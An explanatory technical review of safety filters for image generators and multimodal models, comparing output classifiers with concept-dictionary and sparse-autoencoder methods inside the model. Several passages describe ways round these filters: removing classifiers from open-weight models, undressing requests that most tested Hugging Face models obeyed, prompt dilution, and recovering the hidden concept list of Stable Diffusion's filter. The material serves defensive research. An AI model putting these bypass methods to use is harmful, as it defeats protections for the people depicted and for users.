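# Using concept dictionaries inside multimodal models for content safety filtering

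## How image models work and where a safety filter can sit

Content safety filtering keeps an image model from producing pictures its operator does not want, most often nudity, sexual content, violence or gore. The term also covers preventing chat models from giving harmful answers about images. The usual tool is an output classifier, a separate model that checks a finished image or answer and blocks it if it looks harmful.

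Another family of methods works inside the model. At each layer, a neural network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these vectors, so an image with more nudity has an activation further along the "nudity" direction. A concept dictionary is a large set of such directions, and combining a few of them approximately reconstructs any given activation. Researchers usually learn the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that does this reconstruction. An engineer who knows a concept's direction can check whether the concept is present (detection), change activations while the model runs so that the concept does not appear (suppression), or change the weights so that the model no longer produces it under ordinary prompts (erasure).

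How much this gains over a classifier at the end depends on how the models work, and also on who is running them.

### CLIP

Much of the field rests on CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one vector space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder turns images into vectors, called embeddings, and a second does the same for texts. For each batch of N pairs (N was 32,768), training computes the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, for all N × N combinations of image and text. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. After training, the embedding of a dog photograph lies close to the embedding of the words "a photo of a dog".

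A developer can therefore describe a concept in words, embed the description and measure how near an image lies to it, without first collecting labelled images. Radford and colleagues classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, using only the class names. They matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet images. The same procedure with "nudity" or "gore" as the class names is a crude safety filter.

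### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. Training adds random noise to real images and teaches a network to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program subtracts a little of it, and the cycle repeats, commonly about fifty times.

Denoising full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. All the denoising happens on this grid, and a decoder then turns the clean latent back into pixels in a single pass. Training minimizes the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖², where ε is the true noise,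 z_t the noisy latent at step t, y the prompt, τ the text encoder and ε_θ the network's prediction of the noise.

The prompt enters through cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Each location in the half-formed image has a query vector (a row of Q), and each token of the prompt, a word or piece of a word, has a key and a value (rows of K and V). The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the location receives, so the region where a horse is forming can draw heavily on the token "horse". The number of entries in each query and key vector, d, is used only to control scale.

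Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model whose text encoder comes from CLIP. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the encoder has 123 million parameters, and the denoising network, a U-Net with cross-attention layers at three levels of resolution, has about 860 million. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes how newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux replace the U-Net with a transformer that uses separate sets of weights for text and image tokens, while Imagen and PixArt take their text features from T5-XXL, a language model with 4.7 billion parameters, because CLIP's encoder stops at 77 tokens. A filter fitted to one layer of an old U-Net has no obvious counterpart in these models, so applying results from early versions of Stable Diffusion to them requires further work.

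Chat models that read images work in the other direction, from image to text. In a common design, an image encoder, often CLIP's or a related one, divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. A small connecting network converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for word tokens. The language model then processes picture and word tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. A filter can therefore read or change activations in the image encoder or in the language model's layers. The output classifier classifies the answer's text.

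### One request, six places to intervene

The earliest place to filter an image model is its training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion trained it on web-scraped images without excluding those that the dataset's annotations marked as possibly inappropriate. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) thought that curating the training set would probably prevent more harm than any output filter. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Models whose training pools contained no images flagged by a safety filter still generated unsafe images at rates between 13% and 23%. A stricter filter removed another 14.7% of one pool but lowered the rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. Later fine-tuning also reversed part of the benefit.

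The next place a filter can sit is at the prompt. It may be a list of banned words, a small text classifier or a full language model that checks the request against a policy. Filtering here takes little compute because the model hasn't started generating the image, but a prompt's wording is a poor predictor of what the image will show. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) gathered 4,703 real user prompts that tend to yield inappropriate images, and an automatic toxicity scorer marked only 1.5% of them as toxic.

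The text encoder then turns the prompt into embeddings, which a filter can act on instead of the raw words. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) passes the CLIP text embedding through a small network, measures its distance to stored examples of malicious and benign prompts, and computes a safety score from the distances. Benign prompts go straight to generation. For other prompts, the method looks for the unsafe region in the generated image and alters that part.

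During denoising, a filter can work on the latent, which is gradually becoming a picture, or on the activations of the network that is denoising it. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system called FlowGuard that decodes the unfinished latent, inspects it and stops an unsafe run early. The method of Schramowski and colleagues lets the run continue but steers each step away from a written list of unwanted concepts. Suppression with a concept dictionary can also happen during denoising, or it can act on the text encoder's activations instead.

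The fifth place is the weights. An erasure method edits them once, before anyone sends a request, and the altered model then runs like any other. The last place is the finished image. Stable Diffusion comes with a CLIP-based classifier to check it, and *InGuard* lists several other widely used classifiers, including NudeNet, which detects nudity and exposed body parts, and Q16, which looks for a broader range of inappropriate content.

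Filtering the training data can make a later filter less effective. Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing every inappropriate image, because their method steers away from a concept by using what the model has learned about it. Similarly, an internal filter could not find the concept of a wound in a model that had never learned what one looks like.

### The case for output classifiers

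Defenders of output classifiers first point to their independence from the generator. The classifier needs only the image, so it works with a U-Net, a transformer or a generator whose internals are secret, and it can judge the result even if the prompt seemed harmless. When OpenAI replaced its Images 2.0 generator, it could keep the same safety foundations and add to them, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* of September 2026.

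An external filter is quick to change. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as its classifier. The model is given an instruction that lists ten categories, from hate to political misinformation, and is told to answer yes or no. Adding a category means editing the instruction, whereas an internal method would have to find a new direction or alter the weights again.

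Engineers can also test a safety checker on its own, using a fixed set of images and without running the generator. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) did this with 400 generated images that two people had labelled safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker matched the human labels on 59.0% of them, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and the Moderation API, a general moderation service, on 89.2%. These differences show the risk of accepting the default checker, but they also support the defenders' argument that a deployer can find a better one in an afternoon and swap it in.

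OpenAI's figures suggest that a commercial service relies heavily on such outer layers. On prompts written to elicit sexual content, the generator produced a safe image 10.4% of the time. The moderation stack, which checks prompts, input images and finished pictures, blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% of the prompts resulted in an unsafe image reaching the user. The stack as a whole performed well and provided nearly all the protection in this category, but the card does not report results for the output check separately.

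The classifier also has two smaller drawbacks. It runs only once the whole image is ready, so a blocked request uses as much computing as a successful one. *InGuard* also notes that classifiers trained on ordinary photographs may need adapting to generated ones.

### Leaving the classifier out

The classifier's serious weakness is that anyone can leave it out when the model's weights are public. OpenAI's stack works because every request passes through OpenAI's servers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and write a program that runs it without the classifier. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, Schramowski and colleagues noticed that lexica.art, a public website, produced images that the built-in checker would have withheld, apparently without restriction.

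*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), published in July by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, showed how common it had become to leave out safety filters on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked "Spaces", demos that run a model in the browser, across 14 generative tasks. They had a language model review the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% showed any moderation of outputs, and none moderated prompts or input images. Most of the few that checked outputs used Stable Diffusion's built-in classifier.

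The researchers then took the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces, gave each an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked it once, in plain words, to undress her. Seven complied without any trick wording. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests. To see what real users wanted, the researchers also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which returned only an error message. Of the 1,081 distinct requests received in a week, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual ones targeted a minor.

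The test was small, with only nine models and one request, and a review of a Space's code would miss moderation inside a remote service that the Space calls. Still, the result does not depend on small differences, since in most cases there was no filter to defeat.

Hugging Face could in principle add its own filter. In a letter to the company, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cites reports that the company acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. A week later, AI Forensics' project page *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such images. Finding these Spaces is easier than scanning everything they produce, so the prototype does not necessarily contradict the company's reported position.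 Neither a platform-wide filter nor a tool for finding Spaces would affect a copy of the model on someone's own computer.

Internal detection and suppression also run as extra code alongside the model, so anyone running an open-weight model can delete them as easily as a classifier. Only the choice of training data and the erasure of concepts from the weights leave protection in the model file itself, and further training can undo either. On a company's own servers, where users can't remove the outer filters, internal methods are worth adding only if they catch more unsafe content or do less damage to other outputs.

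### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to produce a forbidden concept in which the concept appears in the output. Lower is better, but the rate means little without a list of the attacks used, because weak attacks make any filter look more effective.

For erasure, the clearest definitions come from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that covers 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. They erase one concept from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, generate new images and have an image classifier label them. If the target is the style of Van Gogh, the three accuracies are:

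- **Unlearning accuracy:** the share of images from Van Gogh prompts that the classifier does *not* label as Van Gogh.
- **In-domain retain accuracy:** the share of images from prompts for other styles that it still labels correctly.
- **Cross-domain retain accuracy:** the share of images from prompts for objects, such as dogs or horses, that it still labels correctly.

An erasure method should score high on unlearning accuracy, in-domain retention and cross-domain retention. Unlearning accuracy alone can be very misleading. Two methods, ESD and UCE, both reached about 98% unlearning accuracy on styles, but ESD retained 81% in-domain and 94% cross-domain, while UCE retained 60% and 48%.

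An image can be recognisable and still ugly, which is why most papers add FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. As *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defines it, one runs a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises each set of activations by its mean (m_w for real, m for generated) and covariance (C_w and C). Then

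FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower means that the two sets are statistically more alike. Scores from different reference sets are not comparable, and FID can part ways with human taste. At the strongest setting of the method of Schramowski and colleagues, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 64% of users judged the filtered images as good as the originals or better.

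The standard prompt set for harmful content is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Schramowski and colleagues collected its 4,703 prompts from lexica.art by searching for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted an image as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The overall rate was 39%, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

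Q16 tends to flag borderline images, and the authors estimate that the combined test has a false-positive rate of about 9%. A filter that lowers the I2P score to about 9% may therefore have removed nearly everything the test can detect. Zhang and colleagues object that I2P has no ground truth for what counts as safe. Their own benchmark has firm labels, but these cover painting styles and everyday objects, which are easier to name than the content safety filters are meant to block.

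## What a concept dictionary is and how one is built

An engineer who wants to read or suppress nudity inside a model first needs its concept direction. A concept dictionary holds thousands of these directions, most of them for harmless concepts. A feature is one entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on a given input. If the directions are d₁, d₂, … and the strengths z₁, z₂, …, an activation h is approximately

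h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

where nearly all the strengths are zero.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that activations have this form. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three conditions. The dictionary has far more entries than the activation has numbers. The directions, scaled to length 1, are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two is close to zero. Each activation uses at most k entries, where k is much smaller than the size of the dictionary.

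A direction is different from a neuron, which is a single coordinate of the activation. A space with 1,000 coordinates has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, so a model that represents more concepts than that has to let them overlap. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, this overlap, called superposition, goes together with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A concept direction usually mixes many neurons. (Some papers also use "neuron" for a feature of the dictionary.)

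A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled activations. Training finds weights w for which w·h is high when nudity is present and low otherwise, where h is the activation. These weights also form a vector, but they only need to separate the two groups, so they may not match what nudity adds to an activation. A keyword list may also contain "nudity", but the strength of a dictionary entry is computed from the activation, so it can be high for a photograph submitted without text.

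### Building a dictionary from examples

The simplest way to get a direction is to collect inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not, run the model on both and subtract the averages:

d = (mean activation on examples) − (mean activation on non-examples)

Features the two groups share cancel out, but any difference besides nudity remains. If most of the nude photographs were taken indoors and most of the others outdoors, the "nudity" direction will be partly an "indoors" direction.

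Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a large curated dictionary for language models in *PaCE*. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a standard collection of English texts, and had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each. They extracted one direction per word and layer from the model's activations on these scenarios. GPT-4 then sorted the words into benign and undesirable for the task at hand. In *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the difference-of-means formula to chat models that read images, with a dictionary of about 15,000 concepts.

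The next step is to find the strengths for a new activation. Sparse coding does this by solving

z* = argmin over z of ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + τ‖z‖₂²

where the columns of D are the directions. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the absolute strengths and pushes most of them to exactly zero, and the third steadies the solution when several directions nearly coincide. There is also a greedy method, orthogonal matching pursuit, which *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes. It picks the direction best aligned with the activation, fits its strength, subtracts the result and looks for the best match to what is left, refitting all the chosen strengths each time.

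To suppress undesirable concepts, the filter subtracts each concept's strength times its direction from the activation and passes the rest to the next layer. The rest includes the part of the activation that the dictionary did not reconstruct. In *PaCE*, Luo and colleagues keep this part because it may carry information, such as grammar, that no dictionary entry covers.

### Why a safety dictionary needs harmless entries

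A two-dimensional example, modelled on the "red apple" illustration in *PaCE*, illustrates the decomposition. Let "person" be the vector (1, 0) and "nudity" be (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and they overlap because their dot product is 0.6. A picture of a nude person produces the activation (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8).

Decomposing it means finding a and b such that a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). The second coordinate gives b = 1, and the first then gives a = 1. Subtracting the nudity part leaves (1, 0), which is exactly "person". (In practice the penalties in the formula shrink the strengths a little.)

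A simpler filter uses only the nudity direction and projects it out of the activation. The dot product of the activation with "nudity" is 1.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6, so the filter subtracts 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). This subtracts too much, because the activation contained only one unit of nudity. The other 0.6 came from "person", which points partly in the same direction. The result's component along "person" is therefore 0.64, when it would be 1 if the filter had removed only the nudity.

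The same thing happens when there is no nudity. A clothed person gives the vector (1, 0). Decomposition gives b = 0 and subtracts nothing, but projection gives a dot product of 0.6, subtracts (0.36, 0.48) and again leaves (0.64, −0.48).

| Activation | Nudity part subtracted after decomposition | Nudity direction projected out |
|---|---|---|
| Person and nudity: (1.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
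| Person alone: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |

Luo and colleagues prove in *PaCE* that projection is the special case of decomposition in which the dictionary contains only the undesirable directions and the strengths are not penalized. If "nudity" is the only entry, the best fit counts part of the representation of a person as nudity. A safety dictionary should therefore also contain entries for harmless concepts, such as people, birds and laptops.

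The example also shows that a probe can differ from a concept direction. A probe with weights (0, 1.25) scores 0 for "person" and 1 for "nudity", so it detects nudity perfectly here, although its weights point in a different direction from "nudity" itself.

With two independent directions in two dimensions, only one decomposition exists. With thousands of directions in a smaller space there are infinitely many, and the penalty on the strengths determines which one is used. Suppose someone adds a third entry, "life drawing", at roughly (0.89, 0.45). The nude person's activation can now be written as 1.79 times this entry alone. A solver that minimises the sum of the strengths will choose this over person plus nudity, whose strengths sum to 2. If the new entry is labelled "benign", the filter subtracts nothing. The outcome therefore depends on the other entries and on who labelled them, and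 enlarging the dictionary can weaken the filter as well as improve it.

### Learning a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its directions from unlabelled activations. In the Top-K version,

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b))
ĥ = W_dec z + b

The encoder matrix W_enc computes a score for every feature. TopK keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder uses the resulting strengths z to rebuild the activation h as ĥ. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the concept directions, and b is a learned offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². The older version has no fixed K. It sets only negative scores to zero and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the λ‖z‖₁ penalty makes the strengths sparse.

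Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only one pass through its encoder. Mencattini and colleagues note that the encoder may not find the best sparse solution. Its speed matters in an image generator, which computes activations at many locations and layers over dozens of denoising steps.

In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) describe an SAE for SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model. It has 10,240 features for activations of 1,280 numbers, with K = 20. The same dictionary serves four blocks of the network and all 50 denoising steps. It accounts for about 60% of the variance in what those blocks add to the activations. A filter that acts only on features cannot act on the other 40%.

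An SAE's features have no names after training, and there can be more than 100,000 of them, too many for people to inspect. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), the usual solution is to gather the inputs that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. In their work on multimodal models, Luo and colleagues use the curated dictionary instead. They initialize the SAE with the dictionary's directions, then label each learned direction as desirable or undesirable based on how close it is to the curated ones.

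Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, separates naming a given feature from finding the features for a given concept. A safety filter needs the second, since the operator already knows what to block. Baker generates images of the concept and uses a segmentation model to mark where it appears in each one. The method ranks features by how much larger their share of the total activation is in those regions than in regions showing other concepts. It then searches for the smallest set of top-ranked features that gives a linear classifier 95% of the accuracy it has with all the features. SAeUron, an earlier method, has to generate and score images for each setting it tries, and Baker's search needs thousands of times less computation than some alternatives. Baker tested the method on 20 everyday objects from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, but objects have clearer outlines than most of what a safety filter has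 to block.

### Tying a feature to a chosen concept

Supervised SAEs avoid the search because their training assigns meanings to some features. *Concept-SAE* (2025) trains part of the code to represent whether and where predefined concepts appear in the image, and leaves the rest free to capture other things. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes the sparse concept structure in advance and trains only a decoder. *CASL* (2026) first trains an ordinary SAE on a diffusion model's U-Net, then learns a small linear mapping that aligns selected features with human-defined concepts. SAEmnesia, also for image generators, uses concept labels to concentrate each target concept in fewer features.

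Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of feature in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They train an SAE with 65,536 features on CLIP's image encoder and score each feature for interpretability (how well a named concept fits it) and steerability (whether increasing its activation makes a downstream model produce that concept). They delete the lowest-scoring features, leaving 30,000, then add new ones for concepts on the user's list that the remaining features don't cover.

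CLIP provides the training targets, so no person has to label images. It scores each training image against the concept names, and the new encoder learns to match those scores. A concept that CLIP recognises poorly will therefore get poor targets. The new decoder learns to rebuild activations so that encoding them again gives the right concepts.

With LLaVA-1.5, an open chat model that reads images, average interpretability rose from 0.154 to 0.244 and average steerability from 0.198 to 0.261, both on scales from 0 to 1. Almost all of this improvement came from deleting weak features, since the retained features alone averaged 0.238 and 0.263. The new features were easier to interpret (0.323) but steered less well (0.231). Their main benefit is coverage, which matters more to a safety filter than average scores do, because the filter can't use a "gore" feature that the dictionary lacks.

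### Concepts that do not fit the dictionary

A filter can miss a concept that its dictionary lacks. If the two-vector dictionary didn't include "nudity", the best fit to (1.6, 0.8) would be 1.6 times "person", with a remainder of (0, 0.8). A filter that keeps the remainder would pass on the original activation unchanged, because it would detect only "person", with an unusually large coefficient.

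Kulkarni and colleagues measured how often concepts are missing from their SAE's 65,536 features, using CLIP-Dissect, a tool that gives each feature the best-fitting name from a list. The features covered 96.3% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two larger lists related to ImageNet. They covered 28.0% of 20,000 common English words, but many common words do not name anything visible. The ImageNet gaps are more concerning because the SAE was trained on that dataset. Some of the missing concepts may still exist as combinations of features, since each feature gets only one name.

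Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) distinguish feature splitting from absorption in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. In splitting, several features share one concept, while in absorption, a general feature misses some cases that specialised features cover. For example, a "nudity" feature could activate strongly on most nude images but not on nude statues, because a "statue" feature covers those instead.

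Klotz and colleagues matched features to human annotations of birds and everyday scenes. They allowed up to three features per concept and counted the concept as present if any of them was active. These groups beat the best single feature for every type of SAE they tried, but all the SAEs performed well below a linear probe trained on the same embeddings.

Splitting also happens across the area of an image. Mencattini and colleagues show that a feature for grass or a staircase can be inactive in the middle of the object, where other features are active instead. They trace this to the training objective, which treats neighbouring image patches as unrelated. Adding a term that favours agreement between neighbours improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but the reconstruction lost some fine detail. Without such a correction, suppressing one feature could leave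 parts of the unwanted content behind.

Dictionaries learned by sparse coding can contain duplicate entries, a problem that curated sets of examples don't have. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a plain sparse-coding dictionary for CLIP had about 9,270 duplicates, and only a quarter of its entries were usable. Two changes to the training reduced the duplicates to about one, but dictionaries from different training runs then matched each other somewhat less closely.

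In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP and three related models. They found that almost all the total feature strength belonged to features that were active almost only for images or almost only for text. A single nudity feature may therefore not respond to both photographs and words, even though CLIP represents them in a shared space.

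Many of the directions had little to do with the difference between images and text. The split between image features and text features came from how an SAE selects features. If images score slightly higher than texts on a feature, a Top-K cut-off can keep it for images and discard it for texts, so a small difference in score decides whether the feature is active at all. An engineer who finds a "nudity" feature by running prompts through CLIP may therefore have one that does not activate on nude photographs. Papadimitriou and colleagues look for a feature's counterpart in the other modality with a "bridge score", which is high for two features that are active on matching images and captions and point in similar directions.

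*VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a shared encoder, designed so that images and texts with similar meanings activate the same features, and a separate decoder for each modality. If one SAE were trained on images and another on text, feature 17 in the first would have no connection with feature 17 in the second.

A user sends a photo of a bottle of bleach and asks, "How do I get my roommate to drink this?" With a photo of lemonade, the question would be ordinary. Neither the image nor the text is harmful alone, so a filter that checks them separately finds nothing to flag.

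The filter has to read activations after the model has combined the image and text. Luo and colleagues' multimodal dictionary meets this requirement because it uses the activation at the last input token inside the language model. But each entry stands for a single term from WordNet, a lexical database, so "bleach" and "drink" could both be strongly active and both count as benign. The model may have a separate direction for poisoning that becomes active in this case. If not, the filter needs a rule about combinations of features. A filter built on CLIP embeddings would always need such a rule here, because CLIP encodes the image and text separately.

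### How good learned dictionaries are

Kulkarni and colleagues tested steerability by giving LLaVA a blank white image, turning up one feature and asking for a one-word description. When they turned up a feature named "dishwasher", the answer was "dishwasher". A feature named "rubble" produced "shadow". Over all 65,536 features, the results were:

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
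| **High interpretability** | 19.87% | 18.84% |
| **Low interpretability** | 36.26% | 25.03% |

About 81% of the features were therefore weakly interpretable, weakly steerable or both. A low score here means below the average for this dictionary, so a much better dictionary could give a similar table. The relation between interpretability and steerability is more informative. If the two were independent, about 17% of the features would be high on both, and the actual figure is barely above that. A feature with a convincing name is only slightly more likely than others to control the concept, so an engineer can't use names alone to choose which features to suppress.

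A second worry is that training the SAE again might give different features. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, changing only the random seed. They matched the features of each pair of SAEs as closely as possible and measured the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.16 across all features, but 0.92 for the 512 most-used features, which carried about 99% of the total activation strength.

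The unstable features include meaningful but rare concepts, such as yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. The researchers used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, in which nudity and gore are probably also rare. The most important concepts for safety filtering could easily be among the least reliable features of an SAE trained on such data. Training on activations from many unsafe images might help, and so might supervision.

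The features selected for a concept can vary even when the dictionary stays fixed. Lei and Yao selected the top ten features for each of eight concepts, then repeated the selection with different seeds. The average overlap (shared features divided by all features in either selection) was 0.525, which means roughly seven of the ten features stayed the same.

It is also fair to question how much training achieves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs for language models with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting weights. When classifiers could use five features at once, the partly random versions did only 3–8% worse. In a stricter test on images, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the features matched to that attribute switched on or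 off accordingly. Trained SAEs responded, while a wholly untrained one scored near zero. The two results are compatible because a classifier can use any correlation, whereas comparing an image with its edited version isolates the concept.

In one type of SAE, dictionaries matched the bird annotations better as they grew, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The researchers therefore recommend moderate sizes.

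Other common quality scores are less helpful for choosing a dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues evaluated 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset. Reconstruction was good in every case, with at least 89% of the variance explained. They then had a language model describe what a feature responds to and predict its strength on new image patches from captions. The average correlation between predicted and true strengths never exceeded 0.44. The standard interpretability scores did not agree with this test, or in most cases with each other. In a user study, the language model's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, but the study used only 14 images, so the plausible range was 0.13 to 0.87.

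### The argument for internal filtering

The case for filtering inside the model rests on six premises:

1. Harmful content has directions in the model's activation space.
2. Engineers can find these directions and name them.
3. Reading their strengths detects the content.
4. Acting on them removes the content and little else.
5. The protection survives deliberate attacks.
6. Outsiders can check that it works.

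A filter that only detects content can do without the premise about removal, but suppression and erasure depend on it.

There is good evidence that usable directions exist for nudity. Lei and Yao took prompts from the I2P set that had produced 139 images flagged by NudeNet. When they suppressed the features they had selected for nudity, the number of flagged images fell to one. A crude edit that spoiled the pictures could also have caused that drop, so the stronger evidence is that the selected features were most active over exposed parts of the body.

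But nudity is an easy case because it is visible in particular parts of an image. Violence often depends on what one person is doing to another, and hateful content on who is being shown and why. Chiaburu and colleagues point to research on concepts that take up several dimensions or interact with one another, and a single direction would only partly capture these. Each category needs its own evidence. Pairs of images that differ only in one feature, such as the presence of blood, would provide it, as the edited birds did.

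Training an SAE without labels and then searching its features for "gore" is an unreliable way to find and name that concept's direction, because concepts can be missing, split or unstable. Starting with labelled examples of gore works better. The linear probes of Klotz and colleagues recovered far more of the annotated concepts than any SAE did from the same embeddings, so the model contained the information but the SAEs had failed to isolate it. However, labelled examples tie the filter to the categories its designers thought of, as a keyword list does.

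## Detecting harmful images by reading concept scores

Detection is the mildest use of a concept direction, because the generator runs exactly as before. The filter computes a score s for the concept and flags the image if

s > t

where t is a threshold that the operator chooses. In the simplest case, s is the strength of one feature. An image model computes a separate activation for each location in the picture, however, so the filter first has to turn hundreds of strengths into one number, for instance by averaging the highest few. Lowering t catches more harmful images but also flags more harmless ones.

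### Stable Diffusion's original filter

Stable Diffusion's developers added a filter of this kind three days before they released the model to the public in August 2022. It works on the finished image. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding e, and the filter compares e with 17 fixed vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which is the CLIP embedding of a word or phrase. It blacks out the image if

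cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ

for any of the 17, each of which has its own threshold tᵢ. Three more vectors stand for "special care" concepts. If the image is close enough to one of these, the filter lowers all 17 thresholds and so blocks some pictures that it would otherwise pass.

The developers published the vectors without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by embedding a long list of sexual terms with CLIP and looking for matches among the published vectors. They identified 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, and the three special-care concepts describe children.

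The filter has no concept vector for violence. When the researchers asked for a picture of a killing, with blood coming out of the victim's mouth, the filter passed the result. It also passed violent pictures of children, because a special-care match only makes the filter stricter about sexual content. These failures come from the list of concepts, and adding "gore" would take one vector and one threshold, although someone would still have to check that CLIP can tell gore from meat on a butcher's counter. The developers said they withheld the concept words to limit users' exposure to explicit content, but this also kept people who built applications on the model from learning that they needed a separate filter for violence.

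Other faults come from the method itself. Rando and colleagues found that adding unrelated detail to a prompt weakens the filter, an effect they call prompt dilution. When they asked for a street scene with an explicit picture on a billboard, about half of the explicit results passed. The vectors used earlier for "person", (1, 0), and "nudity", (0.6, 0.8), can show why. Suppose that a third coordinate represents the street, and that the street fills most of the picture:

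| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with "nudity" | Nudity strength after decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude person | (1.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.89 | 1 |
| Nude person on a billboard above a street | (1.6, 0.8, 3) | 0.46 | 1 |
| Clothed person | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |

The street makes the embedding longer without bringing it closer to "nudity", so the cosine falls. Any threshold low enough to catch the billboard would also block the clothed person. Decomposing the embedding with a dictionary that has entries for all three concepts avoids this problem, but only because the example assumes that CLIP records the nudity at full strength however little of the picture it fills. Rando and colleagues suggest checking each part of the image separately, or retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight.

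The filter also blocks harmless pictures. For a prompt describing Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images, none of them explicit. It blocked none when the researchers substituted Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump near one of the sexual concepts. The sample is small, but the concept vectors are fixed, so an error like this will recur for every user.

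This filter is best described as an output classifier built from concept vectors, though whether it counts as internal filtering is debatable. Like any output classifier, it judges a finished image, needs nothing else from the generator and is easy to delete. It resembles internal filtering because it works by comparing an activation with named concept vectors. However, the image encoder that supplies this activation, unlike CLIP's text encoder, plays no part in generating the picture.

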